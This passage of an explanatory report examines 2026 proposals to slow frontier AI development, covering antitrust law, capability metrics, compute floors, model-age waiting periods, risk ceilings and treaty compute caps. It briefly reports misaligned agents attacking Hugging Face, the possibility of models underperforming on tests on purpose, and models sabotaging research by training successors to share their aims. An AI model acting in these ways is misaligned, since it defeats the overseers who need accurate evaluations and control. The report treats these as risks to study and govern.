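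According to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a different criticism of the older policies in September 2026. He said that they focused mainly on deploying finished models and that the industry now has to pay more attention to development. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe enough, before reinforcement learning runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. A company that refuses to start a run without a convincing safety case has a trigger that works earlier than a test of the trained model. But the company still judges its own safety case unless it lets an outsider decide.

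### Why a joint pause may break antitrust law

Companies that want to turn their separate policies into an agreement risk breaking competition law. Felstead (2026) explains the problem under US law in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, published by the legal site Lawfare. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, regardless of justification.

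Agreements to limit output are a standard example of the second group. If three steelmakers agree to produce less steel, prices rise and buyers have no other supplier to turn to. Developers who agree to pause are likewise competitors agreeing not to develop or release products for a time. A court that saw the pause this way would not consider whether it made anyone safer.

Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. Felstead cites a case in which an engineers' association banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers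 also have to consider years of litigation, private suits for triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

The antitrust risk depends on how developers commit to pausing. If each decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries the highest risk. Contracts with a mutual auditor fall in between, because one developer's failed test still stops another developer's work. A legal duty to pause largely removes the risk, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than conspiring.

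Alaga and Schuett are more optimistic that separate contracts with a third party would avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. Felstead's greater caution seems justified, because competitors could otherwise get round the law by making the same promise to an intermediary. He also points out that the features that make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties, are evidence of an agreement.

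Other lawyers disagree about how serious the danger is. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent catastrophic risks increase output and are lawful. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows competitors to accept limits that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge says the companies have made things harder for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols that would slow releases as a consequence.

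*AI Pacing Agreements*, an October 2026 guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow development jointly from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is easier to defend, but it is not a coordinated pause, because every company remains free to keep training.

Companies face a similar risk in Europe. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they had worked together on cleaner technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The comparison is imperfect because the carmakers held back an environmental benefit rather than a dangerous product, but the case shows that a legitimate joint project does not protect every agreement that results from it.

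### What would reduce the risk

The US government could reduce the uncertainty without a new law. According to the newsletter article *The "Safety" Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Felstead wants new guidelines to specify when a pausing arrangement would fall under the rule of reason. In an earlier Lawfare article, he asked for the same treatment of good-faith safety research.

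A possible model is a 2014 statement in which the agencies said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as useful for sharing information about vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defences. But the statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which a pause requires. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business-review letter stating whether the department intends to object.

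Both approaches are limited because guidance only tells companies how federal agencies intend to use their powers. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue, and courts do not have to follow the guidance. Only Congress can create a new exemption. Congress could also require developers to stop at a stated capability threshold, which Felstead calls the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

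### Whether companies need legal cover first

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him as saying the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption or a law to start giving the public confidence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it.

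The two positions are closer than they seem, partly because Altman and Amodei were discussing different measures. Altman was talking about measures each company can adopt on its own, such as safety cases and independent auditors. Amodei was also considering limits that companies would accept together. Holland & Knight lists training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI among the things Amodei's proposal might restrict. The main disagreement is over safety talks between competitors, which Lehane considers already lawful, while Amodei thinks some of them need a waiver. Neither position implies that, without government help, companies could lawfully agree to stop training.

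*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on 18 September, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk. They still have to prove that the statements amounted to an agreement, but their complaint shows how a public call for coordination can be used as evidence.

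Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Speaking for himself, he feared that the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. According to Mondaq, his department was reportedly considering new guidance.

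Critics outside the government also doubt that an exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the same division, told an interviewer that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety and security. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that safety talks should go ahead without an exemption. These arguments are strongest for sharing test results and warnings. They are much weaker on whether a company may promise its competitors that it will stop a training run.

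Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported on 7 October that AI companies had nevertheless approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, a larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations. Amodei's November essay outlined legislation that would include speed limits on AI development. If Congress imposed such limits directly, companies would not have to agree on them with one another, so the antitrust risk would be much smaller.

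## Specifying a slowdown

A speed limit on AI development, whether Congress imposes it or companies agree on it, must specify a quantity, a way to measure it and a rate that counts as too fast. Inspectors checking a pause only need to see whether certain activities have stopped. In a slowdown everyone keeps working, and a company that trains three models a year instead of four may have slowed down or may just be making a larger advance with each model.

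### A rate and a way to measure it

The simplest limit is a fraction of today's pace, such as half. A limit of half the pace that companies would otherwise reach is much looser if automated research speeds everything up, and nobody can observe a pace that never occurred. A drafter could also limit only acceleration, which would let progress continue at today's speed indefinitely. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, reads "pace" roughly this way in comments that thezvi collected. He compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car. Another commenter in the same post said they had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

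Compute is the easiest quantity to count, but counting it misses improvements in methods. The AI Futures Project suggests testing companies' models, including internal ones, and combining the results in a single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Some tests would stay private so that companies could not prepare for them, but a company might still train a model to underperform on the tests. The project thinks auditors could detect this by having AI systems search the company's work for signs of such training, and by training the model further on research tasks.

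OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for later models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who prefers it to compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

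Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Developers test on different datasets, so their scores are hard to compare. Long chains of reasoning make a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. As models approach that floor, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to mean larger gains in intelligence. A rule that allowed the score to fall by the same amount every year would therefore let capability accelerate.

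Pachocki proposes limits on the level of the score rather than its rate of change. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. PYMNTS notes that he doesn't specify a first limit or a date. These limits would slow progress only if reaching each milestone took longer than building the next model.

### Compute floors

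The AI Futures Project would slow progress by restricting one input, compute. Frontier companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. That leaves at most 5 per cent for everything meant to raise capability, including training, experiments and AI systems that do research. The 100 per cent rule described earlier as a way to impose a pause is the most extreme version of this restriction.

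Under the publication requirement, auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published its code and results, so they would not need to distinguish safety research from capability research. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

Having to publish code can also make safety research less useful, because a company may keep its newest models and methods, which researchers want to study, out of the published experiments. The project would let companies withhold approved details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would start with a floor of 5 per cent for safety and raise it once the arrangement worked. The initial floor is meant to be low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively used all of it for capability research.

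Companies could evade the floors by calling capability work safety research, or by getting training data back from a customer, which is also a loophole in a full pause. They could also meet the floors and still expand capability research by buying more chips. A company that buys 20 more chips can use one for capability research if it uses 14 for customers and five for safety. Buying 20 chips to get one for capability research is expensive, but much less so if customers pay for the 14 that serve them.

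### What a cut from 50 to 5 per cent achieves

Growth matters a great deal in Gan's model, where the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. Suppose a company has been spending half its compute on capability research and the floors reduce this to 5 per cent:

pace after the cut ÷ pace before the cut = √(0.05 ÷ 0.50) ≈ 0.32

The pace falls to about a third. But the company's total compute doubles every six months, so after about 20 months it has grown tenfold, and 5 per cent of the new total equals 50 per cent of the old one. The table leaves out the effect of better models on research.

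| Months after the cut | Total compute, compared with the start | Pace at a 5% share, compared with before the cut | Share needed to hold the pace at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 5% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.45 | 2.5% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.63 | 1.25% |
| 20 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5% |
| 24 | 16 | 1.26 | 0.3% |

The 20 months do not depend on the square-root relationship. If pace rose in direct proportion to research compute, the cut would at first reduce it to a tenth, but the old pace would still return once compute had grown tenfold. The slowdown is then over compared with the company's own past pace, but not compared with what it could have done without the cut. Under the square-root relationship, a company at the same capability that had never cut its share would by then be advancing about three times as fast.

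Better models speed up research too. With Gan's values for this effect, progress returns to its old pace after about fifteen and a half months. Cutting research compute by nine-tenths, to a 5 per cent share, less than doubles the time it takes to go from the bottom to the top of his capability scale, from 18 months to about 33. Of the 15 extra months, 14 fall in the first half of the scale, while the second half takes about four months instead of three.

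The AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, finding that a constant percentage gains most of its time while capability is relatively low. It considers this too early, because going too fast is more dangerous later, and extra time is more valuable once more capable AI systems can help with safety research and governance. The project also assumes that published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of compute. If so, the pace in Gan's model falls only to 45 per cent, and the climb takes about 28 months.

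To hold the pace down, a regulator would have to halve the research share every six months. After two years the allowance would be 0.3 per cent, and a small error in measuring how much compute went to customers could exceed it. A limit on the amount of research compute, instead of the share, would avoid repeated cuts but would still need tightening as methods and models improved. The project would adjust the floors by measured capability. This makes sense, but the regulator would then need a trustworthy capability score after all.

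### A minimum age for models that do research

As an alternative to the floors, the AI Futures Project suggests a rule that companies could use a model in their AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. They could still train new models and sell them to the public. The rule would delay when a model is both capable of sabotaging AI research and in a position to do it, for instance by training its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get each model before the company's researchers did, which would give society some warning.

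Compared with the floors, the rule allows faster progress at low capability levels and slows it more at high ones. Gan's scenario helps to explain why. At full speed, a company reaches 0.18 on his scale from 0 to 1 after nine months and 1 after 18. At month nine, the rule would make it use a model at 0 instead of 0.18, which would lower its research productivity by about a third. At month 18, it would have to use the model at 0.18 instead of 1, which would lower productivity by about 85 per cent. The losses would be smaller for a company that had followed the rule from the start, because it would have advanced more slowly and the gap between its old and new models would be narrower. But a nine-month delay would still reduce productivity more when models improve faster.

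People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less cause to object, because if they are right, a nine-month-old model is nearly as useful as a new one and the rule has little downside.

Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An engineer who asks the newest model to explain an error message may be fixing a customer's product or the next training run. The project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies abused them. A drafter also has to define when training ends. A company can keep improving an old model and use it at once if further post-training does not restart the nine months, but companies will put off repairs if even a small security fix does.

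One variant sets a maximum capability score, instead of a minimum age, for models that do research. The project thinks a fixed maximum would have to be fairly high to work within one country, presumably because foreign competitors would not be subject to it.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

Both rules slow a careful company as much as a reckless one. The AI Futures Project would therefore prefer, in principle, to limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as an employee would estimate the probability that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and forbid the company to exceed a limit on that average of, for example, 1 per cent a month.

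The company could comply by slowing down, choosing a safer design, monitoring its internal models more closely or withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. The ceiling would encourage it to use a safer method even if that method were ten times less efficient, whereas the compute floors would give it no credit for doing so.

The 1 per cent ceiling comes from the project's guess that regulation could cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months, the total risk is 42 per cent, which is close to that figure. But if the ceiling lengthens the climb to 30 months and the companies still run the full 1 per cent each month, the total rises to about 60 per cent. A monthly ceiling therefore limits total risk only if the regulator lowers it as the schedule lengthens or also caps the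 total.

The project concedes that 1 per cent is enormously high. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. But the project argues that even 1 per cent might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is changing so quickly.

A risk ceiling restricts companies most near the end of development. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of full-speed development. With his values, the risk averages about 2 per cent a month for the first fifteen months and about 30 per cent a month for the last three. With limits averaging 1 per cent a month each, three companies would together be allowed about 3 per cent, so the ceiling would barely affect the early stage but would require drastic changes later. The project would set the monthly maximum above the 1 per cent average because the early months might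 carry less risk than the later ones. This higher maximum would restrict the early stage even less.

The ceiling's reliability depends on the assessors. Suppose three of them put a company's monthly risk at 0.1, 0.5 and 5 per cent. The average is nearly 1.9 per cent, so the company fails, but it would pass if the government used the middle estimate. Companies would pressure the assessors, and could present contingency plans that they would abandon in a crisis. The government could also misuse the process against a company it disliked, which is harder with compute floors because they apply equally to everyone. No such system exists yet, and METR's published risk report on AI companies gives no numerical estimates of the kind the ceiling requires.

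### Intervals between releases

A minimum interval between public releases, such as the one described earlier that would grow from two weeks to as many as 24, is much easier to check than any of these rules. It slows public releases equally at every level of capability. It barely slows a company's own research, and only indirectly, because a company with older products may earn less and buy fewer chips, and rivals have less to copy.

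If internal progress is fast, a long interval can also make each release a bigger jump in capability. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed goes from the middle of the capability scale to the top in about three months. With a 24-week interval, the public could go straight from a model below the midpoint to one that outperforms top experts. The minimum-age rule has nearly the opposite effect because it gives companies a reason to release new models before they can use them for research.

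A company could most easily evade the rule by calling a new model an update. It could also offer the model only to selected customers, or keep the old model and give it better tools. The rule would have to define how large an improvement counts as a release, so even this instrument would need a measure of capability.

### What Amodei and Altman mean by pacing

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly that summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also says the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents convinced him that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage.

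His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and the way it trains models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law stands in the way.
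3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

For the second step, The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that companies should work on voluntary standards alongside legislation, because laws take time and AI advances quickly. He also attached conditions to cooperation with China, including restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and better protection against the theft and copying of American models. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that, for the third step, he raised the possibility of an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

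Amodei says pacing means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two days later, Sam Altman also wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow down AI*. The main practice Altman described was a written safety case before any large training run that OpenAI expects to "significantly increase capability".

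Neither text names a measurable rate. A safety case can delay a run by a day or a year, depending on how long the company needs to make a convincing argument. If the arguments are always ready on time, the practice may make training safer without slowing it at all. Amodei's "adequate time" has no specified length either. He comes closest to a number when he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Converting that delay into a rate requires an estimate of when models would otherwise reach those levels. If they were two years away, one extra year would mean two-thirds of the full pace, and two extra years would mean half. If they were one year away, the same delays would mean a half and a third.

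### The waiting period of November 2026

At the end of November both companies added detail. Amodei's second essay outlines legislation with five elements, two of which concern speed. One is a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The other, as Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, is a set of capability thresholds that would block training or deployment of a model whose safety and security had not improved to match its capabilities.

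The waiting period is a minimum-age rule, though much shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested. Unlike the September texts, it contains a number, which implies a rough speed limit. If every generation of models needs help from the one before, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year. But the rule doesn't limit how much better each generation may be. A company could also advance through many small updates, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

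Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety and security work. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations and that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days proposed for the law would delay it by 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Both totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

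The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as without it. If that is right, even a total ban on AI assistance would leave the company at slightly more than half its current pace, and a short delay to the newest model would slow it far less. The rule would become more restrictive if AI took over more of the research, so for now it would mainly limit future acceleration. In support of the 14 days, Amodei says only that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on the next generation immediately.

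OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. OpenAI considers perplexity, together with other tests, the most promising basis for the thresholds. Like Pachocki's proposal a week earlier, this one sets a maximum level that can rise in steps. It might slow AI development considerably, but nobody can say by how much until OpenAI or a regulator names the first threshold and the evidence required to pass it.

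### When a rival keeps racing

A slowdown that makes one country's AI safer can make the world less safe. Gan models a leading country that slows down and a follower that does not. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and by using the leader's published, copied or stolen work, which closes about a tenth of the remaining capability gap each month. The leader's work provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first, but this contribution shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

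Gan finds that a monthly risk ceiling and a minimum age for research models both lower the probability that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe, but raise the overall probability of an AI-caused catastrophe. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the top of the capability scale, where the follower can catch up. There are then two very capable systems, and in the model the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Compute floors do not concentrate the delay at this stage.

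This complicates the AI Futures Project's case for slowing down late. Most of the danger is in the late stage, so that is the best time to slow down if there is no rival, but it may be the worst if a rival refuses to slow down too. The AI Futures Project would tighten the ceiling if China regulated its own companies and relax it if China accelerated. That protects the American lead, but it would make the ceiling least strict when the race was closest.

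The project also points out that slower American progress would leave China less to copy. Gan's model already includes this effect, and the two rules still raise global risk in it. However, that result depends on his assumed values and on a follower that never changes course, and it is not evidence against the same rules in an agreement that binds both countries. For a purely domestic slowdown, Gan suggests reducing what the follower can learn from the leader or achieve through its own research, since either would make catching up take longer.

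### Whether companies could simply slow down themselves

If the heads of AI companies believe that development is too fast, they could slow down their own companies without asking anyone. Häggström makes this criticism of Anthropic, which would like a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days but has adopted a wait of only 14 days while no such law binds its competitors. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which Scott Alexander has argued against.

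The companies reply that slowing down alone puts them at a disadvantage and may achieve little if competitors continue. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. Anthropic has postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh, Amodei considers this a long delay in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

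The reply is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for waiting as little as 14 days when a company acts alone. A company with a lead of a few months can give up several weeks and remain at the frontier, as Anthropic's own postponement suggests. A longer wait would also show whether researchers can work well enough with the previous model, which legislators would want to know before making 60 or 90 days compulsory. Häggström's principle, on the other hand, assumes that a company that stops delays the catastrophe. If a less careful competitor would reach the same point a few weeks later, stopping gains those weeks and whatever attention it attracts. SURA's supporters cannot demonstrate how much attention that would be, or whether it would lead governments or other companies to act, until a leading company tries it.

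## Specifying an internationally enforced compute cap

If a country holds back alone, others can continue, just as other companies can when one company holds back. An internationally enforced compute cap addresses this problem by binding states. Its drafters have to set the limit on training compute, define how to count that compute, and decide what happens to models that already exceed the limit and who may change the limit.

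Of three treaty drafts from 2023 to 2025, two contain a compute cap. The third also sets a compute threshold, but developers may train above it unless auditors find the risk unacceptable.

### Three treaty drafts

The simplest draft treaty is Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Article II sets a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP and a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between the two, developers may build and use AI systems if they show they follow safeguards such as outside audits, risk assessments and information security. Above 10^24, states must prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems by both civilians and militaries. Article II also bans human-level AI and superintelligence, however little compute they take.

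Researchers at MIRI published a much longer draft in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with three limits in Articles II and IV:

- Above 10^22 FLOP, developers must declare a training run in advance and get approval for it.
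- Above 10^23 FLOP, post-training is illegal. This limit mainly concerns models that existed before the agreement.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, all training is illegal.

To get approval, a developer must submit its code and give officials supervised access to its data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be present at the facility and agree in writing. The coalition's technical body can then pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also make exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

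The two drafts differ most in how they treat existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Miotti and Wasil's Article II has no exception for such models, so governments would have to take them from companies and from everyone who had downloaded one. MIRI's agreement lets people keep using them, because many are freely available and nobody could recall every copy.

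*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that leaves national AI safety institutes to set the compute threshold. The institutes would test each model above the threshold at intervals during development, while accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, states would have to pause its development. This is a conditional pause rather than a cap, because the treaty would not prohibit any amount of compute in itself.

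The conditional treaty does not make clear what happens when tests are inconclusive. The institutes are expected to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the treaty requires a pause only if they determine that the model does, which puts the burden on the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so inconclusive results are likely. A cap avoids this problem because inspectors only have to establish how much compute a run used, but it also prohibits large models that would have been harmless.

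| | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Scholefield and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does oversight begin? | 10^21 FLOP | At a threshold that safety institutes choose | 10^22 FLOP |
| Where does the ban begin? | 10^24 FLOP | Nowhere; an audit can lead to a pause | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
| Who oversees permitted training? | Each state | Safety institutes and private auditors | Inspectors from the United States and China |
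| Does it restrict research on methods? | No | No | Yes |
| Who revises the threshold? | A yearly conference, later an international agency | Safety institutes | A technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

How a compute cap defines an operation can matter as much as where it sets the threshold. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers do most large-scale training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and faster to process. Read literally, their definition would exclude nearly all the operations in such a run. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by counting the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

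### How MIRI chose its numbers

MIRI's researchers would rather limit capabilities than compute. They chose compute because a dangerous model may be impossible to contain by the time anyone can test it, as MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains.

Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws cannot show this, because they do not predict particular abilities and they hold only if algorithms and data stay the same, while both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

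MIRI therefore put the main limit below the frontier of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run at MIRI's limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI also left a margin for delay because it assumed that an agreement would take effect one to two years later, when the same compute would produce a better model.

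MIRI calls the main limit a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. Inspectors would not see runs below the 10^22 FLOP threshold, so somebody could use one to try methods developed illegally after the agreement began. MIRI is also betting that even those methods would not produce a superintelligence with so little compute.

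Where to set the cap also depends on its purpose. Someone worried about jobs might want it low enough that no new model surpasses the existing ones. MIRI mainly wants to prevent superintelligence. It hopes the dangerous level is above today's best models but doesn't know how far above, so it recommends staying below the frontier as a precaution.

Other drafters have chosen very different thresholds. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, regulation begins anywhere from 10^21 FLOP to PauseAI's 10^25, a factor of 10,000. One drafter, Tolga Bilge, would start regulation at 10^23 but ban training outright only above 2.5 × 10^25. The spread suggests that drafters based their thresholds more on how cautious they are than on knowledge of where the danger begins.

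Arms control treaties have set numerical limits before, sometimes below what countries already had. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison is imperfect because 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model as methods improve, while a 150-kiloton explosion is equally powerful in any year.

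### What an unmonitored cluster can do

A limit on training compute is easier to enforce if people who want to break it cannot get enough chips. Article V of MIRI's agreement therefore requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of that size to a well-funded university lab's.

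An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, the largest unmonitored cluster performs

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

It reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 18 days and 10^24 after about five years. The table compares this with larger clusters and also includes 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the largest published estimate for a single model.

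| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 5 months |

Scher and colleagues calculate that the 16-chip cluster would take less time, reaching 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. They assume 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed, and 50 per cent utilisation. On either set of assumptions, someone with an unmonitored cluster would need years to break the main limit, and the chips might be obsolete by then.

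The post-training limit is easier to break. Under MIRI's assumptions, 16 chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. A small group could download a powerful existing model and exceed the limit within a few months, without owning a cluster it had to declare. MIRI would let the technical body lower the cluster limit, for example to eight H100s, but small clusters are the hardest to find.

### Restrictions on research

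Because better methods can replace compute, Article VIII of MIRI's agreement also restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled (allowed under monitoring). States would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

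Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary for three reasons. Steady progress would make ever smaller clusters dangerous. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to around two years of normal progress. Finally, researchers might find an entirely different approach to AI that needs few chips.

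*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* supports the first reason. Half of the innovations it lists could have been developed with eight H100s, half the size of the cluster that MIRI would leave unmonitored. But among innovations that take significant resources, the compute required has doubled each year. If that continues, a growing share of new methods will need experiments large enough for inspectors to see.

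The agreement would also make illegal discoveries hard to use. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would be limited to techniques on an approved list, so a developer that secretly found a better method would have to keep its runs small or hide them.

The weakest part of the restriction is the boundary between permitted and prohibited research. A model that helps with scientific discovery in many fields is an application, but it may also be a general-purpose system. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train it may have done both kinds of research. The right to publish is another problem. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 US law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it. The law's compatibility with free speech is still uncertain, because the government dropped a 1979 case that might have settled it. AI research is also much more widespread than weapons research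 was, and companies, universities and hobbyists use its results every day.

With these restrictions, MIRI's agreement comes close to a full pause, even though its central rule is a compute cap.

### Thresholds in current law

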